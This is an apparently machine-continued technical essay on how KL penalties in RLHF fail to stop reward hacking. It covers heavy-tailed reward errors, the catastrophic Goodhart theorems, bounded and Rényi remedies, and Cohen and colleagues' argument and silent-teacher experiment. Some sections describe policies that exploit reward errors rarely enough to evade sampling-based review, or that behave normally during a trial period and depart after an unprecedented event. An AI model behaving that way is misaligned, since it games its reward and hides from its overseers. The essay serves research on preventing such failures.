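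Nor does caution about the score require giving up the penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a pessimistic reward from the KL-regularised objective itself. Instead of a single score, they give each response a distribution of possible scores, and the policy then maximises

−β log E[ exp(−r/β) ],

where the average runs over those possible scores. If they are normally distributed, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. At β = 0.1, a response with an uncertainty of 0.2 in its score loses 0.2 points, enough to make it about seven times less likely than an equally good response with a certain score. When β is very large the formula reduces to the plain mean, and when β is very small it reduces to the worst case.

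A penalty on steep gradients during training could also replace the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that it beat a tuned KL penalty for models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Like PET, this shows that the KL penalty is one of several forms of protection, but neither result shows that a policy can safely optimise a learned score without any protection.

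Any pessimistic score depends on identifying which responses are uncertain, and the robot experiments show how this can fail. One common method trains several reward models and lowers the score where they disagree. Bakshi and Bose trained five and subtracted one standard deviation from their average. On the drawer task, hard search with this score succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with synthetic labels but in 1 of 10 with human labels. All five models had learned from the same labels and made the same mistakes, so they agreed on wrong scores. Across the study, the models' disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

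New labels helped more than extra caution about the old ones. When Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on situations the planner had created, hard search on the drawer improved from 504 to 834. Adding the five cautious reward models raised this to 975, better than the cloned policy.

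## Rare actions with extreme rewards

KL divergence averages over the trained policy's own responses, so a change that affects few responses adds little to it. A KL divergence of 0.1 nats is small, about a seventh of what it takes to make a fair coin always land heads. Yet it is enough to raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 1.2%, or roughly 12,000 times its original value, while the other responses, almost 99% of the total, are distributed as before. This barely changes the policy's average reward if the event earns an ordinary reward, but an event with an enormous reward can account for nearly all of the average.

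### The price of a rare departure

Take a policy that copies the reference except that, with a small probability α, it produces one particular response. The reference produces that response with probability q. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the exact divergence of this mixed policy. The response's new probability is p′ = q + α(1 − q), every other response becomes less likely by a factor of 1 − α, and the divergence is

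p′ log(p′/q) + (1 − α)(1 − q) log(1 − α).

When α is small but much larger than q, this is roughly α log(α/q).

The KL divergence is almost proportional to α but depends only weakly on q. When α is 1%, the divergence is about 0.09 nats if the reference produces the response once in a million times, and about 0.16 nats if it does so once in a billion times.

The departure raises the average reward by α times the response's lead over the average. This gain exceeds the penalty if the lead is more than about β log(α/q). With β = 0.1, a one-in-a-million response needs a lead of 0.9 to be worth producing 1% of the time, and a one-in-a-billion response needs a lead of 1.6. So the policy can gain from increasingly rare responses as long as their rewards grow faster than the logarithm of their rarity.

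### Heavy and light tails

Whether rewards grow that fast depends on the *tail* of the reward distribution, meaning the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above some high value t. The tail is heavy if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential as t increases, and light if it falls at least exponentially fast.

Suppose the reward X has a heavy tail, exceeding t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1. The average reward is 2, and responses that score above t average 2t. Now suppose a policy raises the probability of scoring above t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities among the responses on each side of t.

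At t = 1,000, the probability of a response above the threshold rises from one in a million to 1%. These responses have an average reward of 2,000, so the overall average reward rises by about 20, with a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the probability rises from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. Responses above this threshold have an average reward of two million, so the overall average again rises by about 20, but the KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

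With an exponential tail, where X exceeds t with probability e⁻ᵗ, the same change raises the average by about 10 and the KL divergence by close to 10 nats at any high threshold. With a normal distribution, the KL divergence grows without limit as the threshold rises.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Cost with tail 1/t² (nats) | Cost with exponential tail (nats) | Cost with normal tail (nats) |
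|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.60 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 | 5 million |

The KL divergence is roughly (10/t) log(1/p), where p is the event's original probability. For the power law, log(1/p) is 2 log t, which grows much more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. For the exponential tail, log(1/p) is t, so the KL divergence stays at roughly 10.

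### What the theorems prove

Kwa and colleagues generalise this example. They define the proxy reward as the true utility plus an error, and examine what happens to the utility when training maximises the proxy reward under a KL penalty.

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. It shows that another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small. The proof raises the probability of exceeding a threshold t to c/t, as above with c = 10. This raises the mean by at least about c, because outcomes worth more than t now occur with probability c/t. The divergence is at most about c/t times log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. A distribution is heavy-tailed exactly when log(1/p) eventually falls below any fixed multiple of t, so raising t can make the divergence as small as required.

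Theorem 2 states that light tails rule this out. If the divergence is bounded, so is the mean, and as the divergence goes to zero the mean returns to its original value. This follows from the identity behind exponential tilting, which implies that for every β

E[r] under π ≤ β KL(π ‖ ρ) + β log E[exp(r/β)] under ρ.

For a light-tailed reward, the last term is finite once β is large enough, which caps the mean reward. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the limit of σ√(2K), which Aouad and colleagues proved for normally distributed rewards, to any reward whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. A better training algorithm cannot exceed this limit, because the limit depends only on the reward's tails under the reference policy.

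Theorem 3 extends the heavy-tailed result to language models. A language model's environment is simple, since each chosen token is just appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text. Kwa and colleagues reweight each whole text by a factor that depends only on its reward. By the chain rule, the divergence between the distributions of texts then equals the divergence between the distributions of rewards. They then derive the token probabilities that produce the reweighted texts, which gives an ordinary token-by-token policy with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small total KL divergence.

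Combining the theorems gives the paper's main result. If errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward with a KL divergence from the reference policy close to zero. By Theorem 2, their utility is also close to the reference policy's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

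The penalised objective therefore has no finite maximum for any value of β. In the 1/t² example, the change at t = 1,000,000 raises the expected reward by 20, while the penalty is only 0.15 even with β = 1,000. Raising the probability to 1,000/t instead adds about 2,000 to the expected reward for a divergence of 0.02 nats, which also shrinks as the threshold rises. Exponential tilting fails for the same reason. Its normalising constant Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference, is infinite for any heavy-tailed reward, so the formula no longer defines a policy.

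In the favourable case, covered by Theorem 4, error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit. The optimal policy's utility then grows without limit as β approaches zero. The tilting factor exp((utility + error)/β) splits into one factor for utility and one for error, so under independence the policy shifts towards high utility exactly as it would if utility were the whole reward. Some of the divergence comes from a shift towards high error, but this doesn't lower utility.

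The theorem needs tails lighter than every exponential, such as those of a normal distribution. If the tail is exactly exponential with scale s, the penalised objective has a finite maximum only when β is larger than s, so β cannot approach zero.

### Selecting by a threshold

Kwa and colleagues check that the result is not specific to KL divergence by modelling optimisation differently. They keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, then raise the threshold. They again assume that error and utility are independent.

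If the error is heavy-tailed and utility has a much lighter tail, average utility among the kept responses returns to the reference average (Theorem 5). If the error's tail falls fast enough, average utility instead grows without limit (Theorem 6). Both theorems require slightly more regular tails than the first four do.

The difference comes from how much utility helps a response pass the threshold. With the 1/t² error and a threshold of 1,000, a response with utility 3 is only 0.6% more likely to pass than one with utility 0, because passing depends almost entirely on having a huge error. With a standard normal error and a threshold of 10, the response with utility 3 is more than a hundred billion times as likely to pass as the one with utility 0.

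Kwa and colleagues simulated what happens before the limit, using best-of-n sampling to pick the highest-scoring of up to 65,536 candidates. In most cases, they gave utility twice the standard deviation of the error, so that ordinary differences in score came mainly from utility. With normal errors, utility kept rising. With log-normal or Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, utility rose and then fell in all six combinations, and in five of them it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 candidates. With errors from the Lévy distribution, which is so heavy-tailed that it has no finite mean, selection never raised utility noticeably. Heavy-tailed error alone can therefore produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found with learned reward models.

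### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove that bad policies with high scores exist, but not that every policy with a high score is bad. A policy with a budget of 10 nats could use 0.0002 nats to collect extreme rewards and the other 9.9998 to write better answers. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think that optimising the penalised reward more likely increases both reward and divergence, so utility could rise too.

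They still expect low utility when developers cap the divergence. In their informal argument, the policy controls the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the error, and how extreme those exploits are. Once extreme rewards dominate the average, exploiting the error 10% less often lowers the average reward by about 10%, while lowering answer quality barely changes it. A policy that needs to free up some of its allowed divergence will therefore sacrifice quality first. This argument is plausible but unproven, and it leaves open whether training would ever find the extreme responses.

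The policy may also do worse than the reference. Theorem 2's guarantee about utility holds only if utility itself is light-tailed, including for losses. Suppose the one-in-a-million event lowers utility by 10,000 units. Raising its probability to 1.2% then lowers average utility by about 120 units, while the KL divergence is still 0.1 nats.

### Looking for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models date from 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones.

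The Pythia model and Starling each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Meta's Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, and so did Starling's scores on Llama's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Llama's texts are the more relevant sample, since nobody uses a random token generator as a reference policy.

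A few thousand samples are unlikely to include one-in-a-billion responses, so the team also searched for high-scoring texts directly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method for finding adversarial prompts by repeatedly swapping tokens to raise the score. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33. Its log probability under Llama was −1,339.7, or about −10 per token, which is roughly what one would expect from random tokens.

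Now suppose a policy produces this text 1% of the time. The divergence is

0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.7) = 13.35 nats,

and the average reward rises by

0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33) ≈ 0.026.

The paper prints a wrong sign in both formulas, but its final figures are correct. Producing the adversarial text is a very poor use of 13.35 nats, because a policy could instead use them to restrict itself to the best one in 600,000 of Llama's own responses. At β = 0.1, the adversarial text's reward advantage would have to exceed 130 to outweigh the KL penalty.

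The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it may have missed extreme rewards. Even if the reward is light-tailed, the error might not be, because heavy tails in utility and error could cancel, though Kwa and colleagues think this is unlikely.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy under a KL penalty to attack an eight-billion-parameter reward model with strings of raw tokens, the scores developed an upper tail heavier than a normal distribution's. A second reward model's scores for the output first rose and then fell. The result is a warning, but not quite an instance of the theorem, which requires a tail heavier than exponential under the *reference* policy.

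Kwa and colleagues had to create a heavy-tailed reward deliberately to see the effect in training. They trained Pythia 1B with a reward that rose extremely fast with the number of times the word "the" appeared, and adjusted the penalty to hold the divergence near 0.5 nats. At first the model wrote reasonable text with a few extra instances of "the", but by the end its text was full of them and the proxy rewards exceeded a billion. This made the exploit conspicuous, unlike the rare departures in the proofs. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

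### When error depends on utility

Theorems 1 to 3 hold regardless of how error and utility are related, but the reassuring Theorem 4 and both threshold theorems assume that the two are independent. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds for real reward models. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, which independent, light-tailed error cannot cause, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the texts with the largest errors tend to be bad.

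Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to show how little it takes for the conclusion of Theorem 6 to fail. Utility follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with variance 4 for responses with utility between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Every tail is light, and the error averages zero at each level of utility. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from responses in that middle range with large positive errors, because no other responses have any error. Kwa and colleagues state that average utility among the top scorers goes to 0. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better responses within that range still reach the top more often. With either value, utility stops improving, whereas under Theorem 6 it would grow without limit.

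Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases of dependence, using the threshold model of optimisation. In the first, utility and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When the threshold m is high, average utility among the selected responses is about

m (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

As long as utility varies more than the error, average utility grows with m, whatever the correlation between them. If the error varies more, average utility can fall, even when neither utility nor the error has a heavy tail. For example, if the error has twice the standard deviation of utility and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each extra unit of score lowers average utility by a quarter of a unit.

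Their other case has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when utility is lower. Suppose that, with suitable constants, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², as in the worked example, and utility is never negative and averages 1. Responses scoring above 1,000 then have an average utility of about one millionth, compared with about 1 if error and utility were independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already distinguished a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Dependence between error and utility can turn the weak form into the strong one.

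### What a bounded reward rules out

The most direct remedy is to limit the range of the reward. If every reward is between 0 and 1, changing the policy's behaviour 1% of the time cannot raise the average reward by more than 0.01. More generally, a policy with a KL divergence of at most K nats from the reference cannot raise the average by more than √(K/2), which is about 0.22 when K is 0.1. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that Mroueh applies to rewards. Limiting the reward also ensures that the penalised objective has a finite maximum.

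The reward for a language model with a length limit is always bounded, because the model can write only finitely many texts, but this bound doesn't help if the highest possible reward is a billion. Mroueh points out that reward models usually end in a linear layer, which places no practical limit on the score.

The bound on the reward also must not be too large relative to β. Under exponential tilting, a reward between 0 and 1 can make a response at most exp(1/β) times as likely. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, which can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 2.2%. At β = 0.01 it is about 10⁴³, and the same response can become almost certain if no other response earns the full reward.

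Policies can therefore still exploit pass/fail rewards heavily. If the reference never solves the problem honestly, the tilt that raised correct answers from one attempt in 1,000 to 96% would do the same for code that merely fools the tests. But because the reward is bounded, an exploit has to be common to earn much, so a person who reads a handful of responses has a good chance of seeing it.

The limit also has to apply to each response's reward before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that applies a bounded function to the average reward and then subtracts the divergence. This doesn't help, because a rare extreme reward can still raise the average enough to push the function to the top of its range. The policy can then improve the objective only by reducing the divergence, which brings utility back to the reference level.

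In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of limiting rewards on Gemma2-2B, an open model from Google. Their preferred method subtracts the score of a reference response and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Another language model compared Gemma's answers after one pass through the training data with its answers before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length.

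| Reward | Wins against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference response | 70.8% |

Bounding the reward can clearly help, but the clipped reward was also bounded at every moment, and it failed completely. It may have failed because its range moves upward as the policy's scores rise, though the range of the successful rescaled reward also moves. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit to steadier training of the critic, a network that predicts future reward, and the benefit was smaller with an algorithm that has no critic. The experiment therefore supports bounding rewards as good practice, but it did not directly test bounded rewards against rare extremes.

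Clipping can itself make a reward wrong by discarding information that the designers need. For example, financial returns are heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues observe that a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

### Charging more for rare departures

Another remedy keeps the reward and replaces the KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues propose the *Rényi divergence*, a family of measures with an adjustable order s:

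D(π ‖ ρ) = (1/(s − 1)) log Σ ρ(y) (π(y)/ρ(y))ˢ.

The Rényi divergence of order s approaches the KL divergence as s approaches 1. Because it raises the probability ratio to the power s, a larger s penalizes large increases in probability heavily, even when they affect few responses. When s is 2, the divergence equals the logarithm of 1 plus the chi-squared divergence.

The difference is large for rare departures and small for frequent ones:

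| Change | KL | Rényi, order 2 | Rényi, order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million becomes 1.2% | 0.10 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| The 1/t² example at t = 1,000 | 0.08 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| The 1/t² example at t = 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 4.6 | 10.4 |
| One in 1,000 becomes 96% | 6.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The last row shows the model that learned to solve a problem it had rarely solved before. Rényi regularisation penalises that useful change by almost the same amount as KL, but the policy can no longer get extreme rewards with only a small penalty.

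The optimal policy also changes, giving zero probability to responses whose reward is below a cutoff. It multiplies the reference policy's probability of each remaining response by a factor proportional to (reward − cutoff)^(1/(s − 1)). When s = 2, the factor is proportional to the reward's excess over the cutoff, which is the weighting rule that Bakshi and Bose derived for their robot planner. This solution exists only if the reward has a finite moment of order s/(s − 1) under the reference policy.

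The 1/t² reward has finite moments only below order 2, so this condition holds exactly when s > 2. At s = 3, Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, shows that a policy within 0.1 nats of the reference has an average reward of at most 2.7, compared with the reference average of 2. A KL budget of the same size puts no limit on the average reward.

Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a different class of rewards, whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−tᶿ) for some positive θ, up to scale. These tails can be heavy when θ is below 1, but the class excludes power laws such as 1/t². For rewards in this class, the gain in reward is finite for any order above 1 and any fixed budget. The bound is loose, since it stays well above zero even when the budget is zero. It also covers only the proxy reward, so a policy whose gain is bounded may still exploit errors in that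 reward.

In their main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on proxy scores made heavy-tailed by raising them to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign. A larger reward model, not used in training, measured quality. Quality rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but rose and levelled off with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. Some of this improvement may have come from a stronger penalty overall, because the penalty coefficient was always 1 and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises.

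### Why ordinary sampling would miss it

In the 1/t² example at t = 1,000,000, the policy departs from the reference once in 100,000 responses. A reviewer who reads 1,000 responses has about a 1% chance of seeing a departure. If users send the model a billion requests, about 10,000 of its responses will be departures.

A change to the policy that incurs a smaller KL penalty is also harder to detect by sampling. KL divergence averages the log ratio of the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to a response, and this ratio is also the best evidence for telling the two policies apart. At 0.00015 nats per response, 1,000 responses provide only 0.15 nats of evidence on average, even to someone who can compute both probabilities exactly.

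Counting failures in a sample does not help with events this rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when a behaviour's probability is far below one in n, the estimate from n samples is almost always zero. Such an estimate cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Checking the reward log works better if an extreme response turns up during training, because a score of a million is easy to spot among scores of about 2, though after deployment there may be no score to check.

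In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to extrapolate beyond the sample. They compute the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, rather than checking whether it did. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method requires a specific behaviour to measure, such as giving instructions for making a particular chemical, but when the error in a reward model is unknown, nobody can say in advance which response to test for.

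## Paying once to enter an unlikely branch

A rare departure from the reference policy adds little KL divergence because few responses contain it. A policy can also depart in every response and keep the divergence low, if the departure is short and the reference policy would continue from it in the desired way. After forcing an unlikely opening, the trained policy can copy the reference exactly, and by the chain rule the rest of the response adds no KL divergence.

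Suppose a reference policy answers English questions in English, except that one time in 10,000 it begins in French and stays in French to the end. A policy that always begins in French and then copies the reference has a KL divergence from the reference of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, whether the answer is 20 words long or 20,000. The French opening puts the policy on a *branch*, which is a particular choice and all the text that follows from it.

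Staying on some branches adds further KL divergence. If the reference policy has a 1% chance of switching back to English at each new paragraph, preventing the switch adds about 0.01 nats per paragraph, or 1 nat over 100 paragraphs. If the chance is 50%, the total is 69 nats.

A policy incurs the penalty for entering a branch only once, but the reward can keep accumulating. Suppose a chatbot earns a reward after each reply, with β set to 0.1. Entering a one-in-10,000 branch then incurs a penalty of 0.92 units of reward. If the branch earns 0.05 more per reply, the extra reward exceeds the penalty by the nineteenth reply. The optimal policy, given by exponential tilting, enters the branch in about one in 800 conversations of five replies and in almost every conversation of 100 replies.

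### The imitator and the demonstrator

Designers who want a safe agent would like to keep it close to a person they trust, the *demonstrator*. They can't compute the probabilities of that person's actions, so they train a model to predict them from records and use this *imitator* as the reference policy. A language model trained on human text is an imitator in this sense. *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, which Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell presented at a conference in 2025, argues that this substitution makes the KL constraint unreliable once the agent is good enough at optimising. The argument has four premises:

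1. The imitator gives some probability to actions that the demonstrator would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out.
2. Reinforcement learning can amplify that probability and build a policy on it.
3. Policies that earn nearly the highest possible reward can be simple, meaning that a short program describes them.
4. Simple behaviour is what the imitator is least able to rule out, especially in new situations.

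The first two premises are enough to remove any guarantee that the policy stays close to the demonstrator. KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third and still be far from each other. In an example with three coins, the demonstrator's coin always lands tails. The imitator has seen only tails but allows a 1% chance of heads, and the trained policy's coin lands heads 2% of the time. The demonstrator's divergence from the imitator is only 0.010 nats, and the policy's is only 0.004 nats. But the policy's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, because the policy's coin sometimes lands heads and the demonstrator's never does.

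The other two premises are about how much probability the imitator assigns to bad behaviour, which depends on how it learns. A *Bayesian imitator* keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight. After every recorded action, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability the candidate had assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the candidates' predictions.

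For example, suppose an imitator has records of a teacher's conversations from Monday to Saturday. One candidate, with a weight of one in a thousand, is a teacher who behaves normally on those days and says nothing on Sundays. More data from those days doesn't lower this candidate's weight relative to a teacher who talks every day, because the two candidates' predictions are identical until Sunday. On Sunday, the imitator still assigns a probability of at least one in a thousand to a whole day of silence.

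A policy that stays silent all Sunday therefore has a divergence of at most 6.9 nats from the imitator, however many students speak to it. Most of this comes from the first silent reply, because the imitator in effect treats the policy's actions as evidence about the demonstrator. If the other candidates give silence a probability of one in a million, that one reply raises the weight of the silent teacher from 0.1% to 99.9%, and the imitator then predicts more silence.

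### How the theorem works

To turn this into a theorem, Cohen and colleagues use a Bayesian imitator whose candidates are all the computer programs that could predict the demonstrator. A program ℓ bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations start with more weight. This is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out exactly. The complexity of something, written K, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it.

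An event here is any condition on the interaction history, such as "the conversation has passed a million words". It is *unprecedented* at the moment its condition first holds. The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), on agents that should act cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

Let U be the reward function and E an event that has just happened for the first time. Choose any level of expected reward below the highest achievable. Theorem 1 of the paper says that some policy π exceeds this level and stays close to the imitator ρ:

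KL(π ‖ ρ) < log 2 × ( K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d ).

Here u is the chosen reward level multiplied by the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far, and d is a constant that depends only on the programming language. A rough target keeps K(u) small, because specifying a number to within a factor of two takes little more information than specifying its order of magnitude.

The proof builds a modified copy of every candidate program. The copy behaves exactly like the original until E happens, and from then on it takes the actions that maximise U. It adds only a test for E, a description of U, the target u and some fixed code for the search, so it is at most K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d bits longer than the original. Its starting weight is therefore smaller by a factor of at most 2^(K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d).

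Until E happens, each copy makes the same predictions as its original, so the evidence changes both weights by the same factor. When E happens, the copies together still hold at least a share of 2^(−(K(U) + K(E) + K(u) + d)) of the total weight. From then on, they all predict the reward-maximising course of action. The imitator therefore gives this entire course of action at least that share of the probability that a pure reward maximiser would give it. This bounds the KL divergence by the logarithm of one over the share.

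The bound printed in the 2024 preprint divides by log 2, but the proof requires multiplying by log 2 to convert program length from bits to nats. Dividing makes the bound about twice as large, so it is still true in nats but looser than necessary. If the four terms add up to 1,000 bits, the proof gives a bound of 693 nats and the printed formula gives 1,443.

The bound does not depend on how long the policy acts after E, so a policy can take a million reward-maximising actions with the same total divergence as ten. The bound also holds for every sequence of observations the environment might produce, because the paper defines the divergence by the worst case.

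Kwa and colleagues showed only that some high-scoring policies near the reference are bad. Theorem 1 goes further by covering the highest-reward policy within the KL budget. If the budget is larger than the bound, that policy must get at least the chosen level of reward, which can be close to the highest achievable. If all policies with such high reward are harmful, as Cohen and colleagues fear for advanced agents, then this policy is harmful too.

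### Why more data helps so slowly

A larger record of the demonstrator would remove some candidates but not the problem. Suppose the imitator has records of a billion steps, and one of its candidates copies the demonstrator until step 10¹² and then starts maximising reward. Only data from after step 10¹² can count against this candidate. If the demonstrator carries on as usual at that point, the candidate loses its weight, but a similar candidate that switches at step 10¹⁵ remains, and its description is hardly any longer.

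Cohen and colleagues prove a general form of this. As the record grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come must eventually grow too, because the simplest descriptions run out. But it grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof needs only events of the form "step T has arrived", because some enormous numbers have very short descriptions.

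If the agent doesn't need to act quickly, it can wait for such an event. Until then it copies the imitator, which adds no KL divergence, so by the chain rule the whole KL budget is still available when the event happens. The agent can therefore show low divergence during a trial period and still depart greatly from the imitator later.

The proposition doesn't specify how long the agent would have to wait. The next very simple number may be too far away to matter to any real system, and an agent that needs an event soon may have to use a more complex one. But real deployments have many events that are both simple and near, such as a new calendar year, a user who writes in a language missing from the records, or the first conversation longer than any in the training data.

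### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model from Mistral. They used the base version, which was trained only to predict text. In each episode, the model continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. Plain Mixtral wrote the student's lines with nearly deterministic sampling, and the agent wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a separate network scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

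The teacher's reference policy was also plain Mixtral. The designers of such a system might hope for a teacher kind or helpful enough to make the student happy, and in ordinary conversations a happy student is probably a sign of good teaching.

The team first tried the usual fixed KL penalty on each token, but it did not work. Either the agent found a strategy with so much reward that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They replaced it with a hard KL budget for the whole episode. One output of the agent's network set the fraction of the remaining budget to use on the next token. The program then mixed the agent's preferred token probabilities with Mixtral's so that the divergence equaled the chosen amount. Training ran for six million steps, and the budget rose from zero to its final size over the first three million.

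With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The teacher ended its turn immediately, the student replied with another empty line, and the scoring network gave each empty line a neutral 0.5. This earns more than good teaching because the reward adds up over the episode. For example, if a silent exchange takes 8 tokens, 32 fit into an episode and earn 16 points. If a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens, only six fit, and they earn at most 6 points. The 20-nat agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

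The agent used much of its KL budget in the first few replies, on tokens that started the pattern of silence, and a few more nats on changing the line spacing. Once the transcript showed several empty exchanges in a row, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of it on the same switch to silence, succeeded only some of the time, and had too little left to change the spacing.

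The team had GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compare pairs of transcripts and judge which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The 95% confidence intervals extended 2 to 5 percentage points either way.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against plain Mixtral | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against plain Mixtral | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
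| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The more the agent could optimise, the worse and simpler its teaching became. The judge was not a strong model even then, but it could easily recognise a teacher that never spoke.

A policy can make a one-in-22,000 event certain while staying within 10 nats of its base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral had learned to imitate, even though it stayed within 10 nats of Mixtral. They could not measure the agent's distance from those people, so this conclusion is a reasonable guess about human conversations.

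The experiment did not test the third premise, that policies are simple *because* they maximise reward. Silence probably does maximise this reward, but it is also simple in itself, so a predictor can assign high probability to more silence after several silent replies without representing the reward. In the theorem, by contrast, the imitator assigns probability to complicated actions because a short program could compute them from the goal. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of the experiment and claim support only for the rest of the argument.

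### Total divergence and divergence per token

Ten nats spread over a 256-token transcript averages only 0.04 nats per token, but a low average does not ensure normal text. Cohen and colleagues trained their agents for a further three million steps on 512-token episodes with the same total budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents.

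An agent with a total divergence of 20 nats over 512 tokens was silent more often than one with 10 nats over 256 tokens, although both had the same average divergence per token. The larger total let the agent enter the branch more reliably, and the longer episode gave it more time there.

The total KL divergence is therefore a better guide than the per-token average to how far a policy can move a conversation. A budget of 0.04 nats per token allows 400 nats for a 10,000-token answer. If the policy uses all 400 on the opening, it can enter a branch that the reference would choose once in 10¹⁷³ attempts. The averages in a training log would look the same as if the policy had slightly changed its word choice throughout.

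Even the total KL divergence limits only how improbable the policy's whole course of action can be under the reference policy, not how harmful it is. The average KL divergence per token limits that improbability only when the length is fixed.

In the forum discussion *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, one contributor similarly believes that the KL term works mostly at the level of sentences. The contributor argues that it keeps a model from writing gibberish but hardly constrains its long-term plans, so the model can write elegant paragraphs that lead naturally to blatant reward hacking. This is an intuition without measurements, but the silent teacher fits it well, because each empty reply was a natural continuation of the previous ones. The opening post suggests that designers really want to limit changes in the probabilities of *outcomes* rather than of actions.

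### Objections

The most serious doubt about the theorem concerns computing power. Solomonoff induction weights programs by length, regardless of how long they take to run. A program that finds the best plan for a goal by trying everything is short, so the idealised imitator gives it a respectable weight and predicts its actions correctly. A real network has limited computation for each token. It cannot predict the moves of a planner much stronger than itself, even if it gives substantial probability to such a planner being the writer, and its probability for each brilliant move may be low. The policy would then incur another KL penalty at every such move, not just on entering the unlikely branch. The experiment doesn't settle this, because predicting silence takes almost no computation.

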